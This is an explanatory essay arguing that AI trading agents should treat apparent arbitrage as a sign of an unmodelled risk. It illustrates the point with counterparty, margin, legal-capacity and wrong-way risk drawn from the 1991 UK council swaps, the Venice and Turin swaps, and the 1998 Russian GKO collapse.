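# Why AI agents in finance should treat apparent free money as evidence of a missing risk

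## Riskless trades and the AI agents that may look for them

Arbitrage is buying an asset at one price and selling it, or something that will pay exactly the same, at a higher price, so that the trader profits whatever the asset is worth afterwards. Banks, hedge funds and individual traders look for it. In 2026, software agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can look for it too, and some can place the orders.

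A trader works out that a trade is riskless by using a model, which is a set of assumptions about prices, contracts and rules from which the trader calculates what each position will pay. In what follows, "model" alone means this kind of model, not a language model. An *apparent arbitrage* is a set of trades that, according to the trader's model, makes a profit in every outcome. A *missing risk* is a way to lose money that exists in the world but not in that model. For example, the other party to a contract may turn out to have had no legal power to sign it, or no money to pay.

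### One trade, taken apart

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 on a stock exchange, and a dealer offers a contract to buy the same shares in one month at $102 each. The company pays no dividend in that month. A trader buys 1,000 shares today for $100,000 and signs the contract to sell them for $102,000, a gain of $2,000. Lending the $100,000 for a month at 0.5% would have earned $500, so the trade beats lending by $1,500. This calculation doesn't depend on how the share price moves.

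Each position in a trade is a *leg*. Here the legs are the shares and the contract to sell them at $102. The contract is also a *hedge*, a position whose gains are meant to offset the losses of another. If the shares fall, the contract gains as much value as they lose, and if they rise, it loses as much as they gain.

| After one month | Gain on the shares | Gain on the contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
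| Shares at $80 | −$20,000 | +$22,000 | +$2,000 |
| Shares at $100 | $0 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Shares at $130 | +$30,000 | −$28,000 | +$2,000 |
| Shares at $80, dealer cannot pay | −$20,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |

The trader's model contains the first three rows. The fourth is a missing risk, which comes from the *counterparty*, the party on the other side of a contract. Here the counterparty is the dealer, and the hedge pays the trader only if the dealer meets its obligations. On an exchange, a clearing house usually stands between buyer and seller and takes on much of this risk, but in a private contract the trader bears it directly.

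The dealer has the same worry about the trader, so it asks for *margin*, which is collateral that a trader must post and top up when a position loses value. With the shares at $130, the contract has lost $28,000, and the dealer wants roughly that sum in cash at once. The trader's shares have gained $30,000, but that gain is not cash until the trader sells them or borrows against them. If the trader cannot find the money in time, the dealer closes the contract and claims the $28,000, leaving the trader with 1,000 shares and no hedge. If the price then drops back to $100 before the trader sells, the trader has lost $28,000 on a trade that was supposedly certain to gain $2,000.

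*Leverage* means holding positions larger than one's own capital by borrowing or posting margin. If the trader has only $50,000 and borrows the other half at the same 0.5%, the gain after $250 of interest is $1,750. That is 3.5% of the trader's own money, compared with 2% without borrowing. In the fourth row of the table, the loss rises from 20% of the trader's money to a little over 40%. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI agents that trade options, notes that US rules limit initial leverage on ordinary stock purchases to 2:1, the ratio in this example. Other instruments allow far more. Leverage is most tempting when a trade looks riskless, because the gain per dollar is usually small and the model shows no loss for the borrowing to magnify.

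The last term is *settlement*, the process and rules by which the parties finally pay or deliver on a contract. The dealer might take delivery of the shares. Or the contract might settle in cash, with the dealer paying the difference between $102 and the market price at noon on the last day. Suppose the trader plans to sell the shares at the close, and the price is $101 at noon but $97 at the close. The trader gains $1 a share on the contract and loses $3 a share on the shares themselves. The trader loses $2,000 overall, even though the dealer has paid in full, because the contract used the noon price and the trader sold at the closing price.

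### The no-arbitrage principle

The theory of asset pricing starts from the assumption that gaps like the one in the example do not last. If many traders could see it, their buying would push up the $100 and their selling would push down the $102 until there was nothing left to gain. With a share price *S* and an interest rate *r* for the period, the contract price *F* at which the gap closes is

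*F* = *S* × (1 + *r*) = $100 × 1.005 = $100.50.

The same argument applies if the dealer offers to sell the share in a month for $99. A trader could borrow a share, sell it today for $100, lend the cash, and use the contract to buy the share back. The loan would return $100.50 and the share would cost $99, leaving $1.50 before any fee for borrowing the share. So only one price prevents both trades. Economists value options and many other contracts by the same method. They find a combination of simpler assets that would pay the same in every outcome, and conclude that the contract must cost the same as the combination.

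Let *V*₀ be the cost of a set of positions today and *V*(ω) the set's value at the end if outcome ω occurs. The set is an arbitrage if *V*₀ is zero or less, *V*(ω) is zero or more for every ω, and *V*(ω) is above zero for at least one outcome with a positive probability. If the trader in the example borrows the whole $100,000, *V*₀ is zero and *V*(ω) is $102,000 − $100,500 = $1,500 in every outcome. Under the no-arbitrage principle, market prices allow no such set of positions.

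The words "for every ω" cover only the outcomes that the model's builder thought to list. Calling a trade riskless on that basis assumes that all parties honour their contracts, which the dealer in the table's last row does not; that the trader can hold both legs to the end, which a margin call may prevent; and that the model contains every outcome that can occur, including a noon price that differs from the closing price. *Out-of-model risk* is the chance of loss that comes from the model being wrong or incomplete, as opposed to the losses it predicts. A calculation made inside the model cannot measure this risk. In the example, the calculated chance of loss is zero whether the dealer is a sound bank or a firm about to collapse.

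A trader who calculates a riskless profit has therefore found a conflict between the calculation and a principle that usually holds. The market may have the price wrong, or the calculation may have left something out. An AI agent that finds such a profit should treat it as evidence that its model is missing a risk, and look for that risk before placing or recommending the trade.

Some apparent arbitrages have been real, so the conclusion does not rule out free money. Often, though, only traders with enough capital and the right access could profit from these arbitrages.

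### Agents that advise and agents that trade

An *advisory agent* is an AI system that recommends financial decisions to a person who then acts. A *trading agent* chooses and places orders, with or without a person approving each one. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), draws a similar line. Its core group consists of 80 studies of systems that produce orders, changes of position or portfolio allocations, and excludes systems that only forecast prices.

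The difference matters when an agent makes a mistake. If an advisory agent overlooks a settlement rule, a person who may know the rule still reviews its advice. A trading agent can place an order based on the same mistake within seconds. Human approval of each order narrows this difference, but less than one might hope, because the person often sees only the figures that the agent supplies. In options trading, as Wang and Saxena note, many of those figures come from a pricing model, and the approver cannot check them against a price chart.

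Trading agents reached the general public in 2026 largely through retail brokers. Robinhood, a US broker with more than 27 million customers, opened its platform to them in May. The first version was a beta test limited to shares, and customers had to connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. By the end of September, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and Robinhood (2026) reported that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes these uses as transactions. Robinhood's own wording is broader, and using a tool can mean only checking a price, so the number of trades is probably far lower.

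On 29 September Robinhood announced agents inside its app for customers with no technical knowledge. A customer names the agent, picks a language model from OpenAI or another laboratory, puts money in a separate account and gives instructions in plain English. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement said the agents were "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off. Robinhood also plans standing instructions, which it calls Loops, and suggests using one to "look for opportunities while you sleep". An agent given that instruction and a list of prices will eventually find two prices that seem inconsistent.

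According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice and that a customer who follows an agent is in much the same situation as one who asked a friend. The law on this is unsettled, but if Robinhood is right, the customer and the agent are responsible for noticing a missing risk.

Options come in two types. With a call, the holder may buy 100 shares at a set price until a set date, and with a put, the holder may sell them on the same terms. Traders commonly combine several options. Wang and Saxena give an example of how much the possible loss can depend on one option in the combination. A trader sells a put at $100, buys another at $95, and collects $1 a share for the pair. The trader can lose at most $400. Without the $95 put, the same trade could lose $9,900.

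Robinhood has since announced options trading by agents for all its US customers, though Wang and Saxena found its documents inconsistent about what the agents may do. A support article describes them as buying options. According to the order tool's documentation, they can also sell options if shares, cash or another option limits the loss.

Seven of the 14 brokers that the review site StockBrokers.com covered in September 2026 run their own interface for agents, and eToro, Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let customers connect an agent. The broker Alpaca accepts an agent's options orders without a confirmation step, but rejects any option sale that leaves the potential loss uncovered. Another US broker, tastytrade, requires a trial run before each order, but the agent placing the order also performs the trial. The agent can sell uncovered options there if the customer's account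 allows it.

Wang and Saxena examined 26 options agents and interfaces in detail and found that 17 could execute a trade with no compulsory human step. Fewer than half of those able to place orders had a limit outside the language model to stop a bad order. They also found 215 public code repositories for such agents, 198 of them created in 2026. That count is a poor measure of the money at stake, because 129 of the repositories appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest.

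### Banks and funds

Large institutions have been slower to let agents trade. The best count is for Britain, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the results for that group:

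| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The actions behind the 46% need not be trades, and the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents for any of the sensitive tasks in the survey, such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to within a year. The firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

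Reports on individual firms are consistent with this. The Financial Times reported on 13 November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These firms do use agents heavily for research. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that carry out research independently. It adds that the firm encourages its fundamental investment teams, which judge companies on their business prospects, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but to form the investment case themselves. In this report's terms, these firms' agents are advisory.

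The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, judged in November that agents still played a limited part in systemically important functions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give agents. Human traders expect this handover to take some time, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair's Risk.net article *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026). These traders have a stake in the question, since agents could take their jobs. Retail brokers have already begun handing over authority to agents.

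## Council swaps that the English courts declared void, 1991

In the 1980s about 130 British councils signed interest rate swaps, contracts to exchange interest payments, with about 80 banks. A bank could pair each swap with an opposite one from another bank and earn a small, apparently certain profit. In January 1991 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that councils had never had the power to make such contracts. The banks' swaps with councils were therefore void, but the banks were still bound by their swaps with one another.

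### A swap in numbers

The two parties to an interest rate swap pay each other interest on the same *notional* sum. They use this sum only to calculate the payments, and neither lends it to the other. One pays a fixed rate and the other pays a floating rate, which in London was usually LIBOR, the rate at which banks offered to lend to one another. Normally, the party that owes more pays only the difference.

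Suppose a bank and a council agree a swap on £10 million with one payment a year, in which the bank pays 10% and the council pays LIBOR. If LIBOR is 8%, the bank owes £1 million and the council owes £800,000, so the bank pays the £200,000 difference. If LIBOR is 13%, the council pays £300,000. The council gains when rates fall and loses when they rise.

A prudent council could have a good reason to sign. The Bank of England's *Local authority swaps* (1991), written evidence to a parliamentary committee, explains that councils could borrow cheaply at fixed rates from the Public Works Loan Board, a government lender. Some wanted floating-rate debt instead, because their income tended to move with inflation and so with interest rates. A council that borrowed from the Board at 9.8% and signed the swap above would receive 10%, pay 9.8% to the Board and pay LIBOR on the swap. Its debt would cost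 LIBOR less 0.2%, probably a lower rate than it could get by borrowing at a floating rate directly.

Other councils wanted cash, and in some swaps the bank paid a lump sum at the start and a lower fixed rate afterwards, which made the swap a form of borrowing. Lord Goff, a judge in the later House of Lords case *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v Islington London Borough Council* (1996), thought this feature particularly attracted councils whose local taxes the government had capped. The legal controls on their finances did not cover such payments.

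### The bank in the middle

The bank in the example signs a second swap with another bank, for the same £10 million and the same dates. In this swap it receives 10.1% and pays LIBOR, so it doesn't need an opinion about interest rates.

| LIBOR | Swap with the council | Swap with the other bank | Bank's total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −£200,000 | +£210,000 | +£10,000 |
| 10% | £0 | +£10,000 | +£10,000 |
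| 13% | +£300,000 | −£290,000 | +£10,000 |
| 13%, council's swap void | £0 | −£290,000 | −£290,000 |

In the first three rows the bank keeps the spread of 0.1%, or £10,000 a year. The two swaps cancel each other's market risk, so the only remaining risk is that a counterparty won't pay. The bank knew how to judge another bank, and councils seemed even safer. Euromoney's *When even judges don’t understand the law* describes them as apparently the perfect credit risk, since in theory they could not go bust. According to Lord Goff, "there was thought to be no risk involved" in dealing with them, because they were financially secure and everyone assumed that they had the power to sign.

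### Hammersmith and Fulham

The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham used swaps on a scale that hedging could not explain. It began in December 1983 and did most of its trading between April 1987 and February 1989. It signed 592 swaps in all, with a total notional value of £6,052 million, more than 15 times its March 1989 debt of £390 million. That total overstates the council's position at any one time, because about half of the swaps were no longer open by the end. Even so, the council could have hedged the interest on all of its debt with swaps on a notional £390 million.

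Hammersmith council was betting that interest rates would fall, but they rose from about 8% to 15% in less than a year. With LIBOR at 15%, a council that receives 10% and pays LIBOR on £10 million loses £500,000 a year. In February 1989 Hammersmith suspended its payments, and its auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful.

The Divisional Court held in 1989 that all the swaps were unlawful. In 1990 the Court of Appeal held that some could be lawful, if the council had made them to manage the interest on its actual debt. The House of Lords made the final decision in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), and held that all of them were unlawful.

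Lord Templeman, who gave the main speech, began with the principle that a council, unlike a private person, may do only what Parliament has authorised, expressly or by implication. The Local Government Act 1972 authorised councils to borrow but did not mention swaps, so the banks relied on section 111, which allowed a council to do things that would facilitate its functions or were incidental to them. They argued that a swap which changed the interest on an existing loan was incidental to borrowing.

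The Lords rejected this argument. A schedule to the Act regulated council borrowing in detail, and according to Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*, the Lords found that schedule inconsistent with an implied power to make swaps. A swap also did not replace the interest on a loan, because the council still owed its original lender the original interest, and the swap added a separate speculation. Lord Templeman considered that debt management was not a council function in its own right.

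The missing risk was that a council might lack *legal capacity*, the power to enter into a contract. This is different from default risk. Even if a council had the money to pay, the bank could not make it pay, because in law the contract had never existed.

### One leg left

The bank in the example was now in the position shown in the last row of the table. With LIBOR at 13%, it owed the other bank £290,000, and nobody owed it anything in return. It had paired the swaps to avoid betting on interest rates, but it now had a losing bet that rates would fall.

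A ruling that a swap is void can benefit either party. If LIBOR had been at 8%, losing the council's swap would have saved the bank £200,000. But the council would then have been receiving money and would have had little reason to ask whether it was allowed to sign. Councils had a strong reason to ask when they were paying, so the bank was most likely to lose the swap when it most needed the money from it.

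An order for the council to hand back past payments would not cover the bank's loss. Suppose the two swaps run for five years, with LIBOR at 8% in the first year and 13% in the other four, and the council stops paying after the first year. The bank earns £10,000 in that year. The court then makes the council return the £200,000 it received, but the bank must pay the other bank £290,000 a year for four years, or £1,160,000 in total. Ignoring interest, the bank loses £950,000 on two trades that should have earned £50,000. It could replace the missing swap, but at market prices the replacement would cost about as much as the losses it prevented.

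In the High Court's *Re Interest Rate Swap Litigation* (1991), Mr Justice Hirst set out the British Bankers' Association's estimates for the whole market. The association put the cost of replacing the lost swaps at £500 million to £560 million. It also estimated that if banks and councils returned everything they had paid each other, the banks would receive about £125 million net. On those figures, full repayment would have left the banks £375 million to £435 million short, before interest and legal fees. The estimates may be too high, because they came from the banks' trade body at a time when banks wanted help from Parliament.

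Some banks had used their swaps with councils to hedge risks elsewhere in their business. The Bank of England reported that these banks also had unmatched positions, even though they had asked for and received assurances from councils about the councils' powers. The banks sought a law to validate the swaps retrospectively, but the government refused. Russian courts later left foreign banks with similarly unmatched positions by declining to enforce currency forwards.

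### How much the banks got back

By the end of October 1991 the High Court had 203 live actions, with 42 banks as plaintiffs and 62 councils as defendants. Councils brought ten of the actions, because they had paid out more than they had received. All of the actions depended on *restitution*, the law on returning money that the recipient has no right to keep.

The German bank Westdeutsche paid Islington council £2.5 million on 18 June 1987. Islington made four half-yearly payments totalling £1,354,474, and the trial judge ordered it to repay the remaining £1,145,526. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, only the interest was in dispute. *Westdeutsche decided at last* (Evans, 1996) reports that the Lords split three to two and awarded simple interest from the day of the bank's payment. The lower courts had awarded compound interest. Banks generally pay compound interest on their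 own borrowing, so Westdeutsche recovered its principal but probably not the full cost of being without it.

Birmingham's council also argued that it need not repay Kleinwort Benson, a London merchant bank, because the bank had already passed on its loss through hedging transactions. The Court of Appeal rejected this defence in 1996. Hudson discusses the defence in *An analysis of the decision in Kleinwort Benson*.

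Kleinwort Benson had also made swaps with four councils between 1982 and 1985, and both sides had performed them to the end. The bank had paid the councils £811,208 in total. It recovered £388,114 without much difficulty, but it had paid the other £423,094 more than six years before it sued, normally too long ago to claim. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1998), the House of Lords held by three to two that the claim could go ahead. To do so, they abolished a rule from 1802 that a person who pays money under a mistake about the law cannot recover it. They also held that the six years ran from when the bank discovered its mistake, or could reasonably have discovered it. The ruling meant that a court could reopen a swap that both parties had regarded as finished for years.

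### What a careful reader could have known

According to the Bank of England, nobody voiced doubts about councils' powers until 1987, some five years after the first swaps. Banks, councils and their legal advisers had all accepted the trades. The banks' main precaution was to ask the councils whether they had the power to enter swaps, which was weak protection because a council's assurance could not give it a power it lacked.

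Statutes and case law offered better evidence. The House of Lords had held in 1880 that a body created by statute may not do what the statute does not authorise. The swap market dated from about 1981, so Parliament could not have had swaps in mind when it passed the 1972 Act. In 1986 building societies, a type of mortgage lender, received an express legal power to make swaps. Councils received no such power, and a reader might have wondered why building societies had needed one.

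The Act's protection for lenders was another clue. Anyone who lent money to a council could recover it without having to check whether the council had the power to borrow. A government minister, Baroness Blatch, described this protection on the day of the ruling in a written answer, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA* (1991). The protection did not cover swaps, because a swap is not a loan. A bank used to lending to councils could easily have missed the difference.

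None of this settled the matter in advance. Two senior barristers advised that councils could use swaps to hedge their own debt, and three Court of Appeal judges largely agreed. A careful reader in 1985 would have found it unclear whether the contracts were valid, and that doubt was reason enough for caution when the reward was a spread of a fraction of one per cent. Hammersmith's swaps were an easier case. In June 1988 a banker who had just joined Goldman Sachs's London swaps desk noticed the size of the council's one-sided position and telephoned the Audit Commission, which supervised council auditors. In court the banks conceded that the swaps Hammersmith had made between April 1987 and July 1988 were unlawful.

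An AI agent that checked only the rates and the councils' credit would have approved these trades. It would have found the fault only by asking whether the law allowed the councils to sign the contracts. An AI shopkeeper that nearly agreed to an unlawful contract for onions should have asked the same kind of question first.

### Venice and Turin

English courts faced the question again because many Italian cities had signed swaps under English law. English judges apply the law of a city's own country to decide whether the city had the capacity to sign. If it did not, the contract is void under English law.

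In December 2007 Venice signed swaps with Banca Intesa and Dexia to limit the interest rate on a city bond. The Court of Appeal's *Banca Intesa Sanpaolo S.p.A. & Anr -v- Comune di Venezia* (2023) records that the banks hedged with "back-to-back" swaps from other banks, the same arrangement as in the 1980s. Interest rates then collapsed in the financial crisis, and many Italian cities paid far more under their swaps than they received.

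Until 2020 the banks had the stronger legal case. In 2017 the Court of Appeal had upheld similar swaps signed by the city of Prato. But in May 2020 Italy's highest civil court held, in a case about the town of Cattolica, that local authorities had no capacity to make speculative swaps under the law in force until 2013. It also held that some swaps counted as debt, which the constitution allows local authorities to take on only to finance investment. An English judge called this a radical change from how people had understood Italian law. In October 2022 he applied it to Venice's swaps and held them void.

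The Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge in December 2023. It decided that the swaps were hedges, not speculation, and that they did not amount to taking on debt, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Venice swaps decision sunk by Court of Appeal (Banca Intesa v Venezia)* (2024). Beaver's *Dexia, Banca Intesa Win €55M Venice Swaps Appeal* (2023) put the sum at stake at €55 million. The banks had waited 16 years to learn that their contracts were valid. They had also wanted to argue that the Cattolica decision should not apply to contracts made before it, but the court refused them permission. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Local authority had capacity to enter swaps, but "jurisprudential jeopardy" remains*, warned that later foreign rulings could still upset existing swaps. Someone reading the statutes in 2007 could not have known about a ruling from 2020, but could have found that Italy's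 highest court had not yet decided the question.

The danger has since narrowed, because the Italian court issued two decisions in February 2026 that limit the effect of Cattolica. The English High Court relied on them in June in *Dexia v Torino* (2026). Turin had signed swaps with Dexia's Italian subsidiary in 2006 and had paid about €133 million under them by 2024, when it sued in Italy to get the money back. The subsidiary had hedged with Barclays. The judge held that Turin had no legal complaint merely because rates had fallen and it would have paid less without the swaps. Turin did not take part in the trial and says that English rulings do not bind it. Its Italian case was on hold in June while Italy's Supreme Court considered whether the Italian courts could hear it.

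## Russian bonds hedged with Russian banks, 1998

In 1997 and early 1998 foreign banks and hedge funds bought short-term Russian government bonds that yielded as much as 40% a year in roubles. They agreed in advance to sell the roubles for dollars, often to Russian banks, and calculated a dollar return several times that on US Treasury bills. On 17 August 1998 Russia let the rouble fall, stopped paying on the bonds and barred its banks from paying foreigners on the currency contracts. When a Russian bank had sold the hedge, the fall in the rouble that it covered was also likely to ruin the bank.

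### How the trade worked

The bonds were called GKOs, from the Russian for "short-term state obligations". They made no interest payments; the buyer paid less than face value and received face value at maturity. The currency contract was a *forward*, an agreement to exchange two currencies on a future date at a rate fixed when the contract is made.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar buys 6 roubles, a one-year GKO yields 40% and a one-year US Treasury bill yields 5%. A fund then takes three steps:

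1. It changes $10 million into 60 million roubles.
2. It buys GKOs that will pay 84 million roubles in a year.
3. It signs a forward with a Russian bank to sell 84 million roubles in a year at 7 to the dollar, which will bring in $12 million.

The fund seems to have locked in 20% in dollars. Many of these forwards were *non-deliverable*, meaning that no roubles changed hands. On the last day, one side paid the other the difference between the agreed rate and the market rate, in dollars.

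| Roubles per dollar after one year | GKOs pay | Forward pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $14m | −$2m | $12m |
| 7 | $12m | $0 | $12m |
| 21 | $4m | +$8m | $12m |
| 21, bank does not pay | $4m | $0 | $4m |
| 21, government does not pay | $0 | +$8m | $8m |
| 21, neither pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The no-arbitrage principle gives a forward rate at which this trade earns no more than Treasury bills:

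*F* = 6 × 1.40 / 1.05 = 8 roubles per dollar.

At 8 to the dollar, the 84 million roubles would bring in $10.5 million, exactly what the Treasury bill pays. A bank offering 7 seems to be giving money away because the formula assumes that the Russian government and the Russian bank will both pay. Much of the 40% yield compensated investors for the risk that the government wouldn't pay, and a currency forward doesn't cover that risk.

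Some traders saw this gap and tried to close it. Joe Pimbley joined Sumitomo Bank's derivatives business in New York in 1997, and his *Peasant Logic and the Russian GKO Trade* describes a version of the trade that his new colleagues had made. Their GKOs yielded about 40% in roubles and about 30% in dollars after the forward. They also *shorted* Russia's dollar bonds, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. This cost about 10% a year and left an apparent 20%, which they argued carried no currency or default risk.

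The Sumitomo traders thought Russia was more likely to default on dollar bonds held by foreigners than on rouble bonds, which were held mainly by its own citizens and which it could repay by printing roubles. Sumitomo's head office in Tokyo stopped the trade after one profitable round. Russia later defaulted on the rouble bonds. The short position in dollar bonds would still have gained, because the benchmark Russian dollar bond fell from above $100 to about $50, according to Kahn and O'Brien's New York Times report *Do the Deal and Get Out*. But it would not have protected Sumitomo against a bank that failed to pay on the forward. When Pimbley later asked one of the trade's keenest supporters how it would have done in August 1998, the supporter did not know.

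### August 1998

By the spring of 1998 investors were refusing to buy more GKOs. In July Goldman Sachs arranged for holders to exchange them for longer-term dollar bonds. Some exchanged a total of $6.4 billion, but most declined. *Russia and the IMF* explains that holders expected the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to rescue Russia again if necessary, and so saw no reason to give up "seemingly guaranteed" returns. The IMF had just advanced $4.8 billion. By mid-August the central bank had spent $3.8 billion of it defending the rouble, as its chairman admitted in The Independent's *IMF's $3.8bn lost defending rouble*.

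On 17 August the Russian authorities devalued the rouble, announced a restructuring of the GKOs and declared a 90-day moratorium on certain foreign payments. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Indosuez v. Natl Reserve Bank* (2002), the moratorium prohibited Russian residents from paying non-residents on currency forwards. The rouble fell from 6 to the dollar to 21, and Pimbley writes that the whole top tier of Russia's large private banks failed.

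A fund with the trade in the example now held bonds the government was not paying and an $8 million claim on a bank that was forbidden to pay. Foreigners held about a quarter of the GKOs. Credit Suisse First Boston, a large GKO dealer, complained that the first restructuring plan would have given foreign holders a third of what Russians got. The government withdrew the plan under threat of legal action. One trader told The Independent that Western investors had allowed for a devaluation, but not for a debt restructuring at the same time.

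### The banks that sold the hedges

Inkombank, one of the large private banks that failed, had $45 billion of currency forwards and options at the end of 1997. That was nine times its assets and 100 times its capital, according to Caplen's *EBRD*, an investigation in the magazine Euromoney. A 1% loss on the whole portfolio would therefore have wiped out the bank's capital. Many of the contracts probably offset one another, but even if nine-tenths of them did, a 10% loss on the rest would have been enough, and the rouble lost about 70% of its value.

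The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) bought 2.3% of Inkombank for $6.6 million in early 1998 without discovering Inkombank's derivatives. David Hexter, the EBRD official responsible, told Caplen that Inkombank's management had concealed them. A fund that only wanted a forward would have been even less likely to find them, and so would an AI agent that relied on documents from Inkombank.

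The fund could have asked what a Russian bank would have left if the rouble collapsed. Karen Shepherd, the US director on the EBRD's board, complained that the Russian banks the EBRD had invested in were not lending to businesses. Caplen explains that they were buying GKOs instead. If Russia devalued and defaulted together, such a bank's assets would therefore lose value just when it owed the most on its forwards.

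This is *wrong-way risk*, the danger that a counterparty is likeliest to fail just when it owes the most. Suppose that a bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, but a 60% chance if the rouble collapses. The two figures are consistent if, for example, the rouble has a 3% chance of collapsing and the bank has a 0.2% chance of failing when it doesn't:

3% × 60% + 97% × 0.2% ≈ 2%.

Only the 60% chance of bank failure matters to the hedge. If the rouble holds, the bank owes the fund little or nothing, so its failure does the fund hardly any harm. If the rouble falls to 21, the bank owes $8 million. A fund that uses the 2% chance of failure expects to receive $7.84 million of that on average, but it should use the 60% and expect $3.2 million.

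The difference also changes how rare the disaster seems. A fund that treats the rouble's collapse and the bank's failure as unrelated multiplies 3% by 2% and gets 0.06%, or about one year in 1,700. The correct calculation uses the 60% chance that the bank fails if the rouble collapses, which gives 3% × 60% = 1.8%, or about one year in 56. These probabilities are illustrative, and 60% was probably too low for August 1998 because the moratorium stopped even solvent banks from paying.

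The trade can be a good bet despite wrong-way risk. Suppose that in a collapse the GKOs pay nothing and the forward pays $3.2 million on average. The trade still beats Treasury bills on average if the chance of a collapse, *p*, is below about 17%, because (1 − *p*) × 12 + *p* × 3.2 is then above 10.5. A fund might reasonably take that gamble with a small part of its money.

Borrowing makes the trade far more dangerous. If the fund adds $30 million borrowed at 5%, its return rises from 20% to 65% when all goes well. If the rouble falls to 21 to the dollar and the bank doesn't pay, the fund has at most $16 million and owes $31.5 million, so it is bankrupt even if the Russian government pays in full.

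Credit Suisse had bought Russian government bonds (GKOs) and hedged them with forwards from Russian banks. Kahn and O'Brien reported that analysts expected its investment bank to lose between $500 million and $2 billion in 1998. Later that year, the investment bank's chief executive, Allen Wheat, told a conference in Paris that when he tried to find the cause, the head of market risk blamed the Russian banks' failure to pay, while the head of credit risk blamed the movement in prices. Separate departments had judged the two risks, and apparently neither took responsibility for both happening together.

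Wheat's board said more bluntly that a 40% yield in an unstable country should have been warning enough, whatever the models showed. It called this "peasant logic". Pimbley, who was in the audience, is recalling the talk from memory, and the lesson is easier to draw after a crash. But a Russian mathematician from Merrill Lynch said at the same conference that he had called the trade terrible beforehand, because of Russia's record on its debts. His firm had ignored him and lost a lot of money.

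### The High Risk Opportunities Hub Fund

The High Risk Opportunities Hub Fund was a Cayman Islands hedge fund associated with Warren Mosler's firm III. Within weeks of the default, Institutional Investor's *Why the Emperors Have No Clothes* (1998) put the fund's size at $400 million and cited a source close to the fund as saying it might be forced to liquidate. It later went into liquidation under Cayman law. According to CMRA's *A Cayman Islands Hedge Fund Caught in the 1998 Russian Crisis*, the fund had held GKOs and hedged them by selling roubles short. The fund's trustee hired CMRA, a consultancy, to value the fund's other contracts.

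CMRA says the loss occurred because the devaluation "wiped out the hedge". This can't be right as it stands, because a short position in roubles gains when the rouble falls. Perhaps the hedge gained but its seller didn't pay. Or perhaps the seller paid but the GKOs didn't, which in the example turns a 20% profit into a 20% loss. A fund with enough borrowed money would not survive that either. CMRA doesn't name the seller, so its account doesn't show which happened.

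The failed Russian trade left a liquidator to sort out what the fund owed and was owed on the rest of its portfolio. The fund had about 100 other private derivatives contracts with 12 dealers, including repos (loans secured on bonds) and swaps linked to emerging markets. CMRA had to value every one of them from dealers' quotations in a disrupted market, and each valuation had to withstand a challenge from the dealer on the other side.

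The fund sued the French bank Crédit Lyonnais in New York. The law firm Boies, Schiller & Flexner acted in the litigation, which lasted for years. A *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2023) from a later case cites a ruling in the fund's suit dated 6 July 2005, almost seven years after the default.

### Collecting on a forward

Court records give more detail about another hedge. Between 1997 and July 1998, Indosuez International Finance, a Dutch company, entered into 14 non-deliverable forwards with Moscow's National Reserve Bank. The bank failed to pay on settlement dates in September, October, November and December 1998. The last of these dates came a month after the 90-day moratorium had ended. The bank owed more than $110 million.

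In New York the bank argued that the contracts were void under Russian law, because its deputy chairperson had signed them and only its accountant general could bind it. Ten of the contracts specified New York law and four English law. The courts applied New York law and found the contracts valid, partly because the bank had made it appear that its deputy chairperson had authority to sign. *Indosuez International Finance B.V. v. National Reserve Bank* records an award of $119.7 million, including interest and costs. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the result in May 2002.

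A creditor that had to sue in Russia was in a much worse position. GlobalCapital's *Derivatives In Russia*, by the Moscow lawyer Max Gutbrod, explains that the lower commercial courts treated non-deliverable forwards as gambling. When the parties sign such a contract, nobody knows which of them will owe money, so the courts concluded that it lacked clear mutual obligations and was a bet. Winners could not collect on bets through the courts. English judges had declared the councils' swaps void, whereas the Russian judges only refused to help the creditor collect, but the result for an unpaid fund was much the same.

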